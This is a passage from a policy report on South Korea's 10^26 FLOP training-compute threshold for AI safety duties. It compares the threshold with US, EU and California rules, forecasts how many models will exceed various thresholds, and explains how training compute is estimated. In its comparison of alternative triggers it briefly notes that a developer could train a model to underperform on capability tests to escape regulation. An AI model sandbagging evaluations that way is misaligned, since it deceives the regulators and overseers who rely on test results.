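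Measuring compute in a single unit also lets a regulator compare companies that use different chips and software, though the industry still has no standard way to measure it.

Outsiders can check the figure to some extent. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know roughly how much computing a customer could have done. At the top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s given earlier for an H100, one chip-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. A customer billed for a million chip-hours could have used only about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the Korean threshold, while one billed for 50 million might well have crossed it. The cloud company can tell these cases apart without seeing the model or its training data. This check is much weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because there are no billing records from an independent company.

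Some outside check matters because self-assessment can fail without anyone noticing. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many took no visible steps to comply.

### Who bears the cost

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25. These figures assume cheap rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A developer that can afford such a run can usually afford to test the result. If testing cost $1 million, it would add 1.4 per cent to the $70 million bill, but a university laboratory that had spent $100,000 on its model could not afford it. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of the largest runs, each only once or twice a year.

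This advantage shrinks over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for AI chips. At that rate, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $35 million by late 2026, and the threshold would gradually cover smaller companies.

### Other possible first filters

A legislator who rejects compute as the trigger has to choose another one or examine every model. The table follows Heim and Koessler's comparison for the measures they rate. They don't rate training cost or company revenue, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss, and some of the ways listed for gaming those two are simply the obvious ones.

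| Measure | When known | Ease of measuring | How to game it | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate before training | Easy, though methods vary | Hard without losing ability; creative accounting | Moderate for general-purpose models |
| Parameter count | Before training | Very easy | Change the design or trim the finished model | Weak to moderate; ignores the amount of training text |
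| Training cost | Budget before training | Harder; prices and discounts differ | Move spending to another budget | Much like compute, but shifts with chip prices |
| Tested capabilities | After at least some training | Hard; no standard tests | Pick easy tests or make the model underperform | Moderate to strong |
| Number of users | After release | Easy for online services, hard for downloadable models | Hard, apart from disputes over who counts | Strong for accidents, weak for theft before release |
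| Company revenue | Before training | Easy, from accounts | Train through a separate company | Weak |
| Area of use | Sometimes before release | Easy for single-purpose products, hard for general ones | Describe the product differently | Strong for uses such as hiring, weak for general misuse |

The strongest alternative to a compute trigger is one based on tests of what a model can do. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and a test can reveal a dangerous small model that a compute threshold would miss. But it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could also train its model to do badly on the test. Avoiding a compute threshold is harder, since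 training with less compute generally produces a worse model.

Training cost may be a simpler trigger than compute, but the amount of compute it corresponds to changes with prices. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition would have been harder to meet. If prices halved, a model would need about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP to meet it. As chips get cheaper, a cost threshold protects smaller companies, but it also exempts more powerful models every year.

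Company revenue is the worst first filter. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was small by ordinary business measures but built a highly influential model. A revenue threshold could miss such a company and catch a supermarket chain trying out AI. California's current law avoids this problem because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, revenue only adds to the duties of companies that already meet the compute threshold.

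Compute seems the best of these measures for a first screening of general-purpose models, mostly because those more closely tied to harm become available late or are hard to determine. It has no such advantage for a hiring tool, where a regulator can learn far more from how the tool is used than from how it was trained.

### Newsom's objection

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) framed the choice as whether to regulate models by cost and compute or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when it did something basic, and that it would give the public a false sense of security by ignoring smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

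Researchers are divided too. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some think compute is too poor a proxy to use, and others would accept it only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the critic Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

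The usual defence of compute thresholds is that Newsom offered a false choice. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government would restrict a model only if the tests gave it reason to. Nobody can evaluate actual risks without first deciding which models to evaluate, and testing all of them would be ruinous for start-ups. Heim and Koessler note that estimating risk directly is harder still, because there is little past harm to learn from and things can go wrong in so many ways.

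This answers Newsom's first complaint well, because the developer of a large but harmless model only has to pay for some tests and can then carry on. It does much less to answer his second, because small dangerous models are never tested. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which ten are above the threshold and five are dangerous. If four of the dangerous models are among the ten, the filter catches most of them and avoids 990 rounds of testing. If only one is, the filter avoids just as much testing but misses the other four.

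Which case is more realistic depends on timing. Transformer argues that a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, so testing those gives an early warning. Smaller models may gain the same ability later, as methods improve, and Pistillo and colleagues hope that society will use the time in between to prepare its defences. On this view, a compute threshold works well for spotting new dangers but poorly for containing them once smaller models catch up, and Newsom was right that it shouldn't be a government's only protection.

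Newsom later accepted a compute threshold. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations, and the California Governor's Office praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The newer law mainly requires developers to publish information, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to put safeguards in place. Between the two bills, the experts he had asked for advice, Bommasani and colleagues, concluded that compute thresholds should not be used alone and "may function best when used as an initial filter".

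### Does the defence work for South Korea?

Under South Korea's Article 32, a developer whose AI meets the three conditions is subject to the risk-management duties without a separate testing stage first. This seems to be the use of compute that Heim and Koessler warn against, where the threshold is used to determine the safeguards.

In practice the duties are closer to their proposal than they look. The developer first examines the model, and the remedies depend on what it finds, so a model with few problems should need few safeguards. Article 32 does not require, for example, the same security system for every model above 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also only one of the conditions, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint about harmless large models. The Act deals with his concern about AI in sensitive settings separately, through the rules on high-impact AI.

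The Korean rule is weaker in the order of its steps. Under the two-stage proposal, a developer that crosses the compute threshold examines its model and then learns how risky it is. Under the Korean rule, the developer has to judge whether the model may have wide and serious effects before it knows whether it must examine the model. It could decide after a quick look that the model poses no such risk, and never run the tests that might have proved it wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, that basing the trigger on "systemic risk" leaves private companies to define the risks.

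The EU's procedure at least puts the burden of proof on the developer. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. In South Korea, a developer that decides its model doesn't meet the risk condition apparently doesn't have to tell the ministry. This may not matter much for the most powerful general-purpose models, since it would be hard to argue that they could not have serious effects. It matters more for specialised models and those just above the threshold. The ministry could fix this by requiring every developer whose model reaches 10^26 FLOP to notify it and explain how the other two conditions apply.

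## Choosing the number

The compute thresholds now in law come from two decisions in late 2023. The US government chose 10^26 FLOP, which no released model had reached, and the EU chose 10^25, which the largest models had already passed. South Korea adopted the US number two years later, after the largest models had passed it too.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to define which models were large enough that their developers had to report to the government. Until the department did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations. Developers of models above the threshold had to report their training plans, their precautions against theft of the model and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

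OpenAI's GPT-4 was the largest model known at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The order's threshold was almost five times as high, so the reporting duty was a rule for the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP. The order covered training in progress as well as finished models, and xAI probably did much of Grok-3's training while the order was in force.

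The separate figure for biology made sense because biological models are much smaller. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio or game-playing. A single figure of 10^26 would therefore have exempted every biological model, including any that could help someone design a dangerous virus. South Korea's decree sets one figure for all kinds of AI, so it leaves these models out.

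EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that the aim was probably to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four models above the threshold at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's list from about August 2025, when the EU duties began, has 33, about eight times as many.

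| Threshold | Date | Largest known model on that date | Threshold ÷ that model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 10^26 | October 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Korean decree, 10^26 | January 2026 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |

South Korea uses the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, no model on the market had been trained with that much compute. When the Korean rule took effect, the threshold was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, the same fraction as the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on it.

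### Why the Korean ministry chose 10^26

In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT gave two reasons for its choice: regulation abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", and progress in AI technology. The announcement includes no count of the models above the threshold and no estimate of the burden on developers. It says the ministry's general approach was to put promoting the industry ahead of regulating it and to impose only the minimum requirements, which favours the higher of the two foreign figures. Progress in technology also favours the higher figure, because by 2025 a threshold of 10^25 would have caught many models that were no longer near the frontier, though the ministry did not spell this out.

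The ministry almost certainly meant California's law when it referred to "the U.S. standard." The announcement's attachment gives the EU and California figures for comparison but leaves out Executive Order 14110, which had been void for ten months.

But the ministry proposed 10^26 before California's law existed. The figure was already in its draft decree of September 2025, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique from the Washington think tank ITIF, and Newsom signed the California bill only at the end of that month. Until then, the US precedents were the revoked order, California's bills and the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era export rule that the Trump administration had also dropped. The later uses of 10^26 probably all derive from the order, so South Korea seems to have adopted a figure that US officials chose in 2023 as a stopgap.

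Having the same threshold as California is useful regardless of how South Korea arrived at the number. A developer near California's threshold already has to calculate its training compute, and it can use the result for South Korea too if both governments count compute the same way.

### What critics said about the figure

The US organisations that criticised the draft mostly wanted to drop the compute threshold rather than raise or lower it. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, conceded that the duties were not onerous but asked the ministry to judge AI by its capabilities instead of compute. It complained that the threshold would mainly affect American developers, possibly in breach of South Korea's trade commitments, and would miss DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model it considered as capable as those the rule would cover.

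The first complaint is factually correct. All the models that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP come from American companies. A 10^25 cutoff would also cover Chinese, French and Saudi developers, but 26 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are still American.

Covering DeepSeek-V3 would be harder than CCIA's complaint suggests. The model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the EU's threshold. South Korea would have to lower its threshold about thirtyfold to cover it, and would then regulate a great many weaker models, including many American ones. No single compute threshold would satisfy both of CCIA's complaints, which is consistent with its view that compute is the wrong measure. CCIA wanted the ministry to review the threshold regularly if it kept one.

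ITIF also wanted compute removed from the Act, and proposed that the government's AI safety institute test models after release instead. It argued that a threshold high enough for large language models might miss powerful vision models, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP in its search, which supports the first point. ITIF does not settle whether image generators need the same safety duties as the largest language models.

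The ministry kept the 10^26 FLOP cutoff, but BSA expects a ministry working group, set up in March 2026, to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

### A method for setting the figure

A regulator that doesn't want to borrow a number can work one out in five steps:

1. Decide which models the rule should catch.
2. List existing models with their estimated training compute.
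3. Mark the candidate thresholds on the list.
4. Count the models and companies above each one, now and over the next few years.
5. Weigh the models that each threshold would miss against the needless burden it would impose.

Erben and colleagues describe two possible aims for the first step. A regulator may want to spot new abilities early. It then needs to examine only the largest models at any time, so its threshold should rise as those models grow. Or it may want to cover every model that reaches a given level of ability. Its threshold should then fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less compute. A regulator that pursues both aims with one threshold will have reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

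Erben and colleagues prefer the first aim and recommend a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator has a limited number of people who can assess models. The Korean rule seems to have a similar aim, because it also requires that the AI use the most advanced technology. The rest of this example therefore takes 10 to 20 models as the target and checks thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP against it.

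### Models above each threshold

Few developers publish their training compute, so the list relies on estimates. When Epoch AI knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on, or which chips were used and for how long, it calculates the compute from those. Otherwise, it often fits a curve relating compute to test scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores.

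Epoch AI checked this second method by hiding the known figures one at a time and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

The counts below cover the models on Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, plus Grok 4. Epoch AI identifies Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary that includes data from July 2026.

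| Threshold | Known models above it | Companies | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | 12 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3 Opus and 30 others |
| 10^26 | 3 | 2 | Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | None |

Only Grok-3 and Grok 4 fairly clearly belong in the 10^26 row. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It considers the most reliable figures in its database accurate to within a factor of three, and even a third of 4.6 × 10^26 is above the threshold. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and its notes give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may well fall below the threshold.

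Other models could belong in that row. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would reach 10^26 if the true figure were 1.6 times higher. Eight more models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI says only that they are probably above 10^25. It also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it can't rule out that they are above it.

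No Korean model appears on the list. LG's EXAONE 4.0, one of the larger Korean models of 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than a thirtieth of the Korean one. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore made no immediate difference to a developer training at that scale.

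These estimates suggest that at least the two Grok models already met the compute condition in January 2026, when, as Jie reported, the government said that no model qualified. Grok-3 was nearly a year old by then and arguably no longer among the most advanced models, but that is harder to argue for Grok 4, which was six months old. The government may also have been unwilling to accept an outside estimate as proof that a model had crossed the threshold. In that case, only the developer could have shown that its model qualified.

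### How fast a fixed threshold ages

The count for one year soon goes out of date because the largest training runs keep growing. If they grow fourfold a year, they are ten times as large after t years, where 4^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7. A threshold equal to the largest run on the day the government adopts it would be a tenth of the largest run after 1.7 years and a hundredth after 3.3.

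The time needed for a tenfold increase in training compute is not very sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. A tenfold increase takes 1.4 years at fivefold growth and would take 2.1 years at threefold growth. Compute rose 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok-3, which fits the higher rate of about fivefold a year.

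South Korea's year of preparation and its grace period on fines together last at least two years. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs become sixteen times as large in two years. A threshold that began at five times the largest run would then be less than a third of the largest run, so a law can lose its original purpose without any change to its text.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning estimate how many models will exceed each threshold by forecasting the total compute available for AI and then dividing it among models.

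- They project that the compute used for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, in which the lower one counts three times as much.
- They assign 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
- They assume that the largest model of the year takes somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute.
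- They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The 2023 figures illustrate how the last stage produces a count. Training used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. Models from a tenth of that size up to the full size together used about 1.22 × 10^26. If they averaged 10^25 each, there would have been about 12; there were actually 11. Kumar and Manning's program draws model sizes at random until it has used up the compute in each size range. It repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range of estimates.

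The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with a range expected to contain the actual total nine times out of ten.

| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

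The number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year, but the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The count in the table therefore grows because the largest models move further above the threshold.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within their ranges. They had also used data from those years to build the model, which weakens this evidence. Their database covers only notable models, such as those with many users or a high training cost, so it misses some smaller ones. The totals may also differ from the number of models covered by a particular law. For instance, South Korea would not count a model available only in China, but it might count a substantially modified version of an existing model as an additional one.

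Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts by forecasting spending on the largest training cluster. It converts this into compute using chip prices and the length of training runs, then estimates how many other models will come close to the largest. Its central forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. By 2030 the central figure is over 200. The 2027 forecast is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both used the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

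Forecasts for the lower threshold can be far less certain than they appear in either the table or the headline. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

### What has happened since

Three known models had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, which was the bottom of the forecast range of three to eleven and below the median of seven. The forecast for 10^25 FLOP did better, since the number of models on the mid-2025 list was already within the range forecast for the end of the year.

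Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs also seems to have stalled. Grok 4 took only slightly more compute than Grok-3, and Epoch AI's summary from the second half of 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold each year after February 2025, one would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, nine times Grok 4's figure.

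Developers changed how they used their compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because market pressure left no time to scale up its newer post-training methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to very large runs. Grok 4's enormous training run had not made it much better than smaller rivals, so other developers had little reason to train at that scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

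The other explanation is secrecy. Stanford HAI reports that the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold the number of parameters and the size of the training data, the two figures outsiders most need to estimate training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 might therefore be missing from the public record. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship model after GPT-5. But it predicted only that the model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, which was probably below the Korean threshold.

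So the forecasts could still be right despite the low count, but the count means that the ministry can't monitor its threshold from public sources. Compulsory notification of every model above 10^26 FLOP would solve this problem too.

### Comparing 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27

Subtracting each year's median forecast from the next gives a rough idea of how many new models a regulator would have to deal with each year.

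| New models in | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 2 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 8 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 17 |

If the target is 10 to 20 models a year, 10^25 is already too low, 10^26 suits 2026 and 10^27 suits 2028. If growth in the compute used for the largest training runs has slowed, 10^26 will remain suitable for longer. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. GPT-4, for example, would always be above 10^25, even if its abilities became ordinary.

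South Korea could exceed the limit of 20 more easily than a regulator that tests models itself. Korean developers do the assessments and send the results to the ministry, which could probably handle 30 or 40 submissions a year. Testing also costs developers little compared with a training run at this scale, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Setting the threshold too low would therefore do less damage in South Korea than one would expect from the count alone.

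The 10^26 threshold has a serious weakness, which is that it can miss some of the most advanced models, the ones the rule is aimed at. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the second half of 2025, also fell below 10^26, because it took less compute than GPT-4.5. The Korean compute condition would then have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, although the two were about equally capable.

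A regulator could choose a threshold that isn't a power of ten. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover seven of the models with numerical estimates, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It would probably also cover some of the eight models without estimates, bringing the total close to the target of 10 to 20. But two of the seven, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023, are estimated at exactly 5 × 10^25, so small errors could change the count. Using a figure other than 10^26 would also lose the convenience of matching California's threshold.

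A threshold of 10^27 would cover no known model today. It would be closest to the 2023 US order, which required reports on models that did not yet exist. It could suit a government that wanted only advance warning of a jump in scale, but it would be a poor sole trigger for safety duties because those duties would apply to no model now in use.

On these figures, 10^26 was a defensible choice for South Korea in late 2025, though a threshold nearer 5 × 10^25 would have fitted the stated aim better. The other two conditions in Article 32 strengthen the case for the lower figure, because they can exclude old or harmless models that a low threshold lets in but can't add a dangerous model that a high threshold leaves out.

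### Why proposed bans use other figures

Some proposals would ban large training runs or require a licence for them, with thresholds ranging from about 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements of this kind and treats the threshold as the amount of compute above which someone could break the agreement.

If the Korean threshold misses a model, the ministry goes without a risk assessment, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe may have failed if its threshold misses a training run. Someone who fears that outcome will choose a low figure, with a margin for better training methods, while someone who wants to stop only runs larger than today's will choose a figure near the top of the range.

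A low threshold is also much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. A developer needs only 100 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, and these draw about a hundredth of the power and fit in an ordinary building. South Korea faces less of this problem because its rule applies to companies that offer AI on the Korean market, which have to make themselves known to customers.

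## Counting a model's training compute

Developers estimate a model's training compute from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. Each method multiplies a few numbers, and the two results are usually within a factor of two of each other. Deciding which computation to count is harder, and South Korea and the EU may reach different totals for the same model. The difference matters most when one company modifies another's model, because the total can then also determine which company has the safety duties.

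### Estimating compute from the model's design

For most language models, training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues attribute two of these operations to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four to the backward pass, in which the software works out how to correct the parameters.

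| Stage | Work for each parameter and token | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Multiply the input by the parameter and add the result to a sum | 2 |
| Backward pass, correction | Work out how the parameter affected the error and add this to a running total | 2 |
| Backward pass, earlier layers | Pass the parameter's share of the error back to the layer before | 2 |

In the toy model that learned "heavy rain", each extra parameter added only four operations because the model had a single layer, with no earlier layer to pass the error back to.

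Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations if the model uses all its parameters for every token. That is about 10^26 FLOP, just enough to reach the Korean cutoff.

D includes repeated passes over the same text. In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about ten trillion. A developer that counted the text only once would report less than a hundredth of the true figure.

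N can be much smaller than the model's advertised size. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software sends each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. If the trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Korean cutoff. An outsider who used the advertised trillion would overstate the compute tenfold. Developers sometimes also freeze part of a model, such as when teaching an existing language model to handle images. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token, because the software doesn't compute a correction for it.

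The formula leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but a developer that trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed calculation.

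### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

C = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. If the developer adds chips partway through, it applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

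The share of top speed is the least certain of these numbers. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. At 20 per cent, the same 20,000 chips would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and at 60 per cent they would need 96. Someone who knew only that a company had used 20,000 chips for 145 days could therefore place its training compute between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but could not tell whether it had crossed the Korean cutoff.

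A chip's top speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts operations equally in every format. With 8-bit numbers, the 20,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days at the same 40 per cent of top speed. A developer that mistakenly used the 16-bit speed in its calculation would report half the true total.

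Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, suits a threshold meant to track a model's ability. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If a developer mixes formats and can't count the operations in each separately, Erben and colleagues recommend calculating the total from the hardware's speed in the shortest format, which may overstate it.

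The training compute of some newer designs is harder to count. BitNet stores each parameter as a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce a count of 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^24. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saving, not by counting operations. Replacing a multiplication and an addition with one addition would only halve the number of operations, so under the Commission's rule the count should stay far closer to the original. A regulator that accepted the lower figure would exempt the model from safety duties because it uses less energy.

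### How far off the estimates can be

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference matters most for a model near a threshold. If a developer calculated 8 × 10^25 FLOP from the design and 1.12 × 10^26 from the hardware, whether the model had reached the Korean cutoff would depend on the method used.

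Part of the gap can come from a common way of saving memory, in which the software discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a count of every operation the chips performed would be a third higher than the formula's result. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work.

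Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, and would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26, the mean is about 9.5 × 10^25, just below the Korean cutoff. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25.

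If the same margin applied in South Korea, a developer could report 8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^26. A cautious developer would therefore check any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25 more closely, because the true figure could be over the 10^26 cutoff.

The estimate also changes during development. The Commission expects developers to make one before the first large run. If that estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring compute during and after training, since a longer run or extra fine-tuning could still put the model over the threshold.

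### The methods in the Korean guidelines

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the drafts of September 2025, the ministry's safety guidelines offer three ways to measure cumulative compute:

- **Theoretical estimation** presumably means calculating the figure from the model's design, as in 6 × N × D.
- **Empirical or statistical estimation** probably means inferring the figure from similar models whose compute is known, much as Epoch AI does with test scores.
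- **Hardware logs** are records of what the chips did, which supply the numbers for the hardware formula.

The ministry released the guidelines on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, their topics include how to determine which AI is covered and who is responsible for it.

Before a training run, a developer can estimate compute only from the design. After the run it has logs, which should be the best evidence. Statistical estimation is mainly useful to someone who has neither the design nor the logs, such as a company that wants to modify a model whose developer has published little about it.

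If operators can choose the method, one near the cutoff can pick whichever gives the lowest figure. The developer with estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP could report the first and avoid the obligations that apply above the cutoff. Requiring both a design estimate and a hardware estimate would prevent this and add little work for a company that already keeps records of its chips and training data.

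### Which computation counts

The formulas give the compute for one stage of training, and the operator must then decide which stages and supporting work to add together. Article 3(2) of the draft Safety Notice, as BSA quotes it, includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Pre-processing means preparing training material, for example by running a small model over billions of web pages to remove spam. The draft allows operators to leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities".

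BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution. Suppose a developer has used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP on training and another 3 × 10^24 on filtering web pages for quality. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the model reaches the cutoff only if the filtering counts. The draft names pre-processing as something that counts, but the developer could still argue that the filtering made no substantial contribution. To test that, it would have to train a second model on unfiltered pages, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Nobody will do that, so the developer's own opinion would probably decide the matter.

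An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives more detailed rules. Its general principle is that developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it also lists specific inclusions and exclusions. The table compares these with the likely results under the draft Korean Notice. Most of the Korean entries are inferences from the two clauses BSA quotes.

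| Computation | EU guidelines | Draft Korean Notice |
|---|---|---|
| First large run and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
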